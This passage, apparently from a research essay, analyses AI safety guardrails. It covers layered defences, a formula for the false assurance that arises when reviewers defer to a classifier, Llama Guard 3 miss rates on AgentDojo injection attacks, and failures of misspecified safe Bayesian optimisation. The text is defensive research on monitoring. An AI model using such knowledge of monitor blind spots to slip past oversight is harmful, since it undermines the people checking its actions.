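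Another participant, who works on guaranteed safe AI, said the approach provides layers of protection, each with holes, and admitted that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer. Engineers who tune machines with safe learning algorithms already work in layers. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) recommends combining its algorithm with physical interlocks and emergency shutdown, because the algorithm's error bounds may not hold for the real machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees for only some modules of a system still leave people with less to control.

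#### When an extra layer makes things worse

An extra layer can do harm if people relax because of it. Suppose human reviewers miss 10% of harmful actions when they check everything. A guardrail then takes over the first check, and the reviewers skip a share $s$ of the actions it passes. If the guardrail misses a share $m$ of harmful actions and the two make errors independently, the share that gets past both is

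$$m\left(s+0.1\,(1-s)\right)$$

Ray found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. It falsely blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both tests. At a 15% miss rate, adding the classifier helps unless the reviewers skip more than 63% of what it passes. At 46%, the combination is worse than the reviewers alone if they skip just over 13%.

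The risk of false assurance can therefore be measured, and it depends on how well the guardrail recognises the kind of harm at hand. Ray concludes that calling a system a "guardrail" adds nothing to its measured ability to tell violations from harmless actions. A theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked adds nothing to that ability either.

#### Using the bound as a score

A bound can be numerically wrong and still rank actions usefully. At the first step of the bandit experiment, the cautious set gives 81% for an arm with five features and the posterior average gives 14%, but both rank the ten arms identically, by number of features. The strict guardrail blocked so much because the threshold didn't suit its estimates. An operator with records of harmful actions could instead set the threshold by conformal calibration.

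The gap between the two estimates is also useful. If the average is low and the maximum is high, the theories disagree, and the guardrail can send the action to a person instead of blocking it. But if all the theories miss the same harm, the gap is small and the ranking may be wrong too.

Tests on current agents suggest that the benefits vary. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions gave useful protection in some settings, but it could also reduce the number of completed tasks and use much more computation. These guardrails don't compute a Bayesian bound, so the results are better evidence about imperfect world models than about the theorems. In *Towards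 Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu similarly warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would run a Bayesian guardrail with the true theory left out of the class. None of the studies discussed here does this, but research on safe Bayesian optimisation comes close. In that research, an algorithm searches for a machine's best settings while trying to avoid any whose performance falls below a safety limit. It fits a probabilistic model to past results and tests only settings that the model predicts are safe.

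*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested such an algorithm with a length scale four times the true one. The length scale sets how quickly performance changes between nearby settings in the model, so the model treated performance as much smoother than it was. The paper reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but also 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst test function. These figures conflict if every function had the same number of runs, because the worst function's violation rate can't be below the average. On either figure, at least about 9% of runs on the worst function were unsafe. Using the wrong family of curves with the right length scale seems to have mattered less.

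A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), explains why this is hard to prevent. The safety proof needs an upper limit on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, and there is no known way to derive that limit from the information engineers usually have about a machine. If the limit is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper proposes an algorithm, LoSBO, that relies instead on limits on the measurement noise and on how fast performance can change. Engineers may be able to estimate these limits from experience, but they can still get them wrong.

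The true model doesn't always have to be in the class. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent stays safe if the worst case in its set of models is at least as bad as the truth. For a harm bound, this condition is the inequality the theorem is supposed to prove, so it can't be used to prove the bound. But researchers can measure how often it holds in a simulation.

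Guardrails that learn their model can also work well in favourable conditions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared guardrails built from learned models with one built from the true model. In most environments, both kinds had about the same number of safety violations. The learned guardrails at first classified every action as unsafe, so they needed a fallback rule until they had more data. The bandit experiment had no such rule, so its episodes ended when every action was blocked.

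The exploding bandit would be a good setting for the missing test, but deleting only the true string from the class would make the test too easy. Unless every feature adds reward, the class would still contain a string that counts one more feature as adding reward, and that string predicts at least as high a reward for every arm as the true one does. As long as it stayed in the cautious set, the guardrail's harm estimate would be high enough.

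A harder version would include a kind of effect that no theory in the class allows for, such as two reward-raising features adding an extra 2 to the average reward when they occur together. An arm with only those two features would have an average reward of 4 and explode on about 45% of pulls. None of the 1,024 strings predicts an average above 2 for this arm, so the guardrail would report a risk of at most 2%, whatever the value of $\alpha$ and however many explosions are observed.

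Researchers could vary the extra reward from 0 to 2 and record the explosions, the reward earned and how often the guardrail allows an arm whose true risk is above the threshold. Comparing these results with those for the posterior average would show whether the cautious set still gives extra protection when its theorem no longer applies, and how large the omission can be before that protection is lost.
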